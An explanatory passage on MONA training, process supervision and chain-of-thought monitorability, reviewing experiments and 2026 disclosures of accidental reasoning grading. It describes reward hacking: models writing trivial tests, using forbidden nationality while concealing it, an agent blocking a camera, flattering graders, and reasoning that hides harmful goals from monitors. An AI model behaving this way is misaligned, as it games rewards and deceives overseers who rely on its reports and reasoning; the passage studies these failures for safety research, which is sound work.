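| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial test cases because they make the next step easier. MONA doesn't favour either trivial or thorough test cases, so it makes the model neither more nor less thorough. In the experiment, the model trained the ordinary way learned to write simple test cases and received a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model received less reward but wrote better programs.

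The second test used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Both training methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. But the ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. Its decisions broke the rule even though its text appeared to follow it. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

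The third test was a simple grid world. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the dishonest one takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not.

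The researchers also made the approval in the grid world less accurate. The agent then had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but even when the approval was very noisy, some number of steps let it do so without any hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues then deliberately violated the second premise by replacing the overseer's opinion in the loan task with a trial run. A frozen model made the loan decision, and the result became the approval score. The hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model. *Math-Shepherd* labels also come from a separate model's completions, so one of the cheapest ways to label steps is unsuitable for preventing this kind of hacking.

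The tests were deliberately simple. The language tasks had two steps each, and the researchers told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve. The results support the theory about incentives, but they don't show how well MONA would train an agent for a task with hundreds of steps.

### Judges who don't understand a good step

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. As Uesato and colleagues point out, developers can train a system to design computer chips by measuring the chips' power consumption and area, without knowing how to lay out a chip. But they would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each step of the design.

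Even experts may reject the best step, as the commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 did at first. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move.

They reply that evaluating a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an agent can still learn strategies that its overseer wouldn't have thought of. Uesato and colleagues suggest helping the judges by training them or giving them AI tools. This help is limited when the value of a step depends on everything that came before it. For example, an agent that has spent a week tracing a fault in a large program may know why an odd-looking check is worth running, but a judge who reads only the proposed check may have to repeat much of that work to tell whether it is useful.

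A better-informed judge isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market whose traders forecast how well a loan summary will score. Traders who noticed that the summary revealed the applicant's nationality would forecast a high score, and the judge would unknowingly reward the violation. The judge therefore has to assess whether a step is acceptable as well as whether it will succeed.

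MONA also doesn't prevent a model from exploiting mistakes that a judge makes within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test case and returns the expected output, without solving the problem. A model can also use flattery within a single response. If a learned grader gives high scores to empty sentences, MONA doesn't correct that.

MONA thus removes the incentive to prepare a trick over many steps, but not the incentive to persuade the judge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is progress because tricks within one step are often easier to detect. How much easier depends on the size of the step. A judge may spot a bad line of code in a short change but miss it in a step that adds ten thousand lines.

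### Harmless steps with a harmful total

Suppose the shop agent proposes each week to shorten the return period, which starts at 30 days, by one day. A manager who considers each proposal separately might approve them all because each change looks unimportant, and after 30 weeks customers could no longer return anything.

The manager could avoid this by reading the earlier proposals too. The second premise allows this, because it excludes only the consequences that follow the step being judged. Developers can also let each step cover more of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that judges can evaluate accurately. Judges may miss the purpose of a very small step or a trick within a very large one.

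Even when a harmful combination gets through, MONA doesn't reinforce it for its eventual benefit. Harm would have to come from another source, such as a judge's mistaken preferences or an accident. The risk of an accident can still add up over many steps. If each approved step had an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm that no judge could foresee, 200 steps would have an 18% chance of causing it at least once.

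A model may also have learned to pursue long-term goals before this training, or may learn to do so as a side effect of it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking that comes from reinforcement learning, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. This is a real loss when the measurement is reliable, as in Go, but when it is faulty, the agent with the lower score may do better work, as in the programming test.

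OpenAI was more optimistic when it announced its process supervision results in 2023. Safer methods often perform worse, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". OpenAI said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in maths, because the PRM chose right answers more often than the ORM did. But the experiment only used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how much performance an agent loses when its training ignores the consequences of its actions.

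Competition could make even a small loss in performance hard to accept. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure, but the parts then lose their separate, understandable roles. Image recognition and language processing both developed in this direction. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself with a component that rejected any change that made the system harder to understand. A reader of their post asked why developers under strong pressure to optimise for results would include such a component.

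The following years favoured the reader's view. RLVR became a major stage of training, and DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without a PRM.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an intermediate version of MONA that counts the rewards of the next few steps and uses approval for everything beyond them. Counting more steps generally improves performance but gives the model more opportunity to hack the reward. In January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. They intended it for systems whose failures people can no longer reliably detect, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

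### Hidden reasoning

In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. An agent could therefore think for hours before proposing an action, and the overseer could judge only the proposal. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted tighter limits, so that systems do less computation that people can't interpret and each component has a clear role.

Hidden reasoning is part of the process but usually not part of the text people use. For anyone other than the model's user, it is mainly useful as evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating on a test. The monitor is usually another language model.

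OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, although monitors did very poorly on one test of sycophancy. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability.

Developers now generally avoid grading hidden reasoning, because training on such grades can make the reasoning less informative to overseers without improving the model's behavior. OpenAI describes the reasoning as a private space where a model can think without punishment. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

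Under this policy, developers can still read the reasoning and use it to stop an agent in the middle of a task or to find a faulty reward, as long as the training score doesn't depend on the reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not keep it informative forever. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes there. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

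### Accidental grading in 2026

Two leading developers disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally broken their own policy. In an April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's hidden reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred only in office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

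Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model solved them just as well, so it evidently wasn't relying on a private meaning in the exact wording. The test doesn't show whether the reasoning leaves anything out, and Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of how it reasons.

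Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) points out that this wasn't the first case. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear.

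Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain hidden reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 0.02%. The same check would have about a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of inputs. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the hidden reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

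OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to search its past training runs for graded reasoning. Some of the language models that graded its recent models had access to those models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability unaffected, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, deliberately grading the reasoning in various amounts left several of its properties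 unchanged. All but one of those experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects that such measurements could miss. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 of every million trajectories, too few to change an average. But the training run may have been large enough to teach the model not to mention the goal anyway. The reviewer put the chance of damage of roughly this kind at perhaps 3%.

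In that case, monitors might still notice a harmful action, since planning one usually takes some reasoning. But researchers would lose an early sign that the model had a harmful goal, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn to leave such signs out.

### Which parts of the path to reward

OpenAI's 2023 position seems to contradict its current policy. In 2023, it wrote that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways people approve of, and that the resulting reasoning is more likely to be interpretable. By 2025, it was saying that no one should penalize a model for the content of its chain of thought.

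Part of the contradiction arises because the meaning of "process" has changed. In 2023, a model's maths solution was both its reasoning and the text a reader would use. Reasoning models separate the two, so developers can treat them differently.

| Part of the path | Who uses it | Case for rewarding its steps |
|---|---|---|
| Visible explanation | A reader who wants to learn from it or check it | Good, if the grader recognises sound steps |
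| Actions in the world | Everyone whom the actions affect | Good, if results are easy to tamper with and judges can assess a step in advance |
| Hidden reasoning | Overseers who look for signs of misbehaviour | Weak, since the grades may reduce its value as evidence |

The type of step also matters. Uesato and colleagues note that in maths, rewards for steps and for answers mostly favour the same text. The two rewards conflict when cheating earns a high reward for the result but the grade for the steps discourages any mention of cheating. The 2023 experiments therefore gave little reason to expect the same benefit for reasoning about misconduct.

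But Redwood Research notes that rewards for visible text can also change hidden reasoning, and considers it very plausible that this matters more than the small amount of accidental grading. Length limits can affect it too, by encouraging a model to write down less of its thinking. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language graded hidden text directly, though only by counting words.

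A ban on every reward for hidden reasoning might also rule out useful ones. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. If two outputs are equally likely beforehand, reasoning that reveals which one will follow provides one bit of information, while reasoning that leaves them equally likely provides none. The method doesn't need a monitor or labels for good and bad thoughts, so it doesn't directly punish a model for admitting something.

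They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict. However, reasoning can predict an output perfectly without mentioning a motive that didn't affect it. For example, the shop agent might want to hide complaints but send the rating form to everyone this month because the manager is watching. Its note would earn full marks even if it contained only "send the form to everyone."
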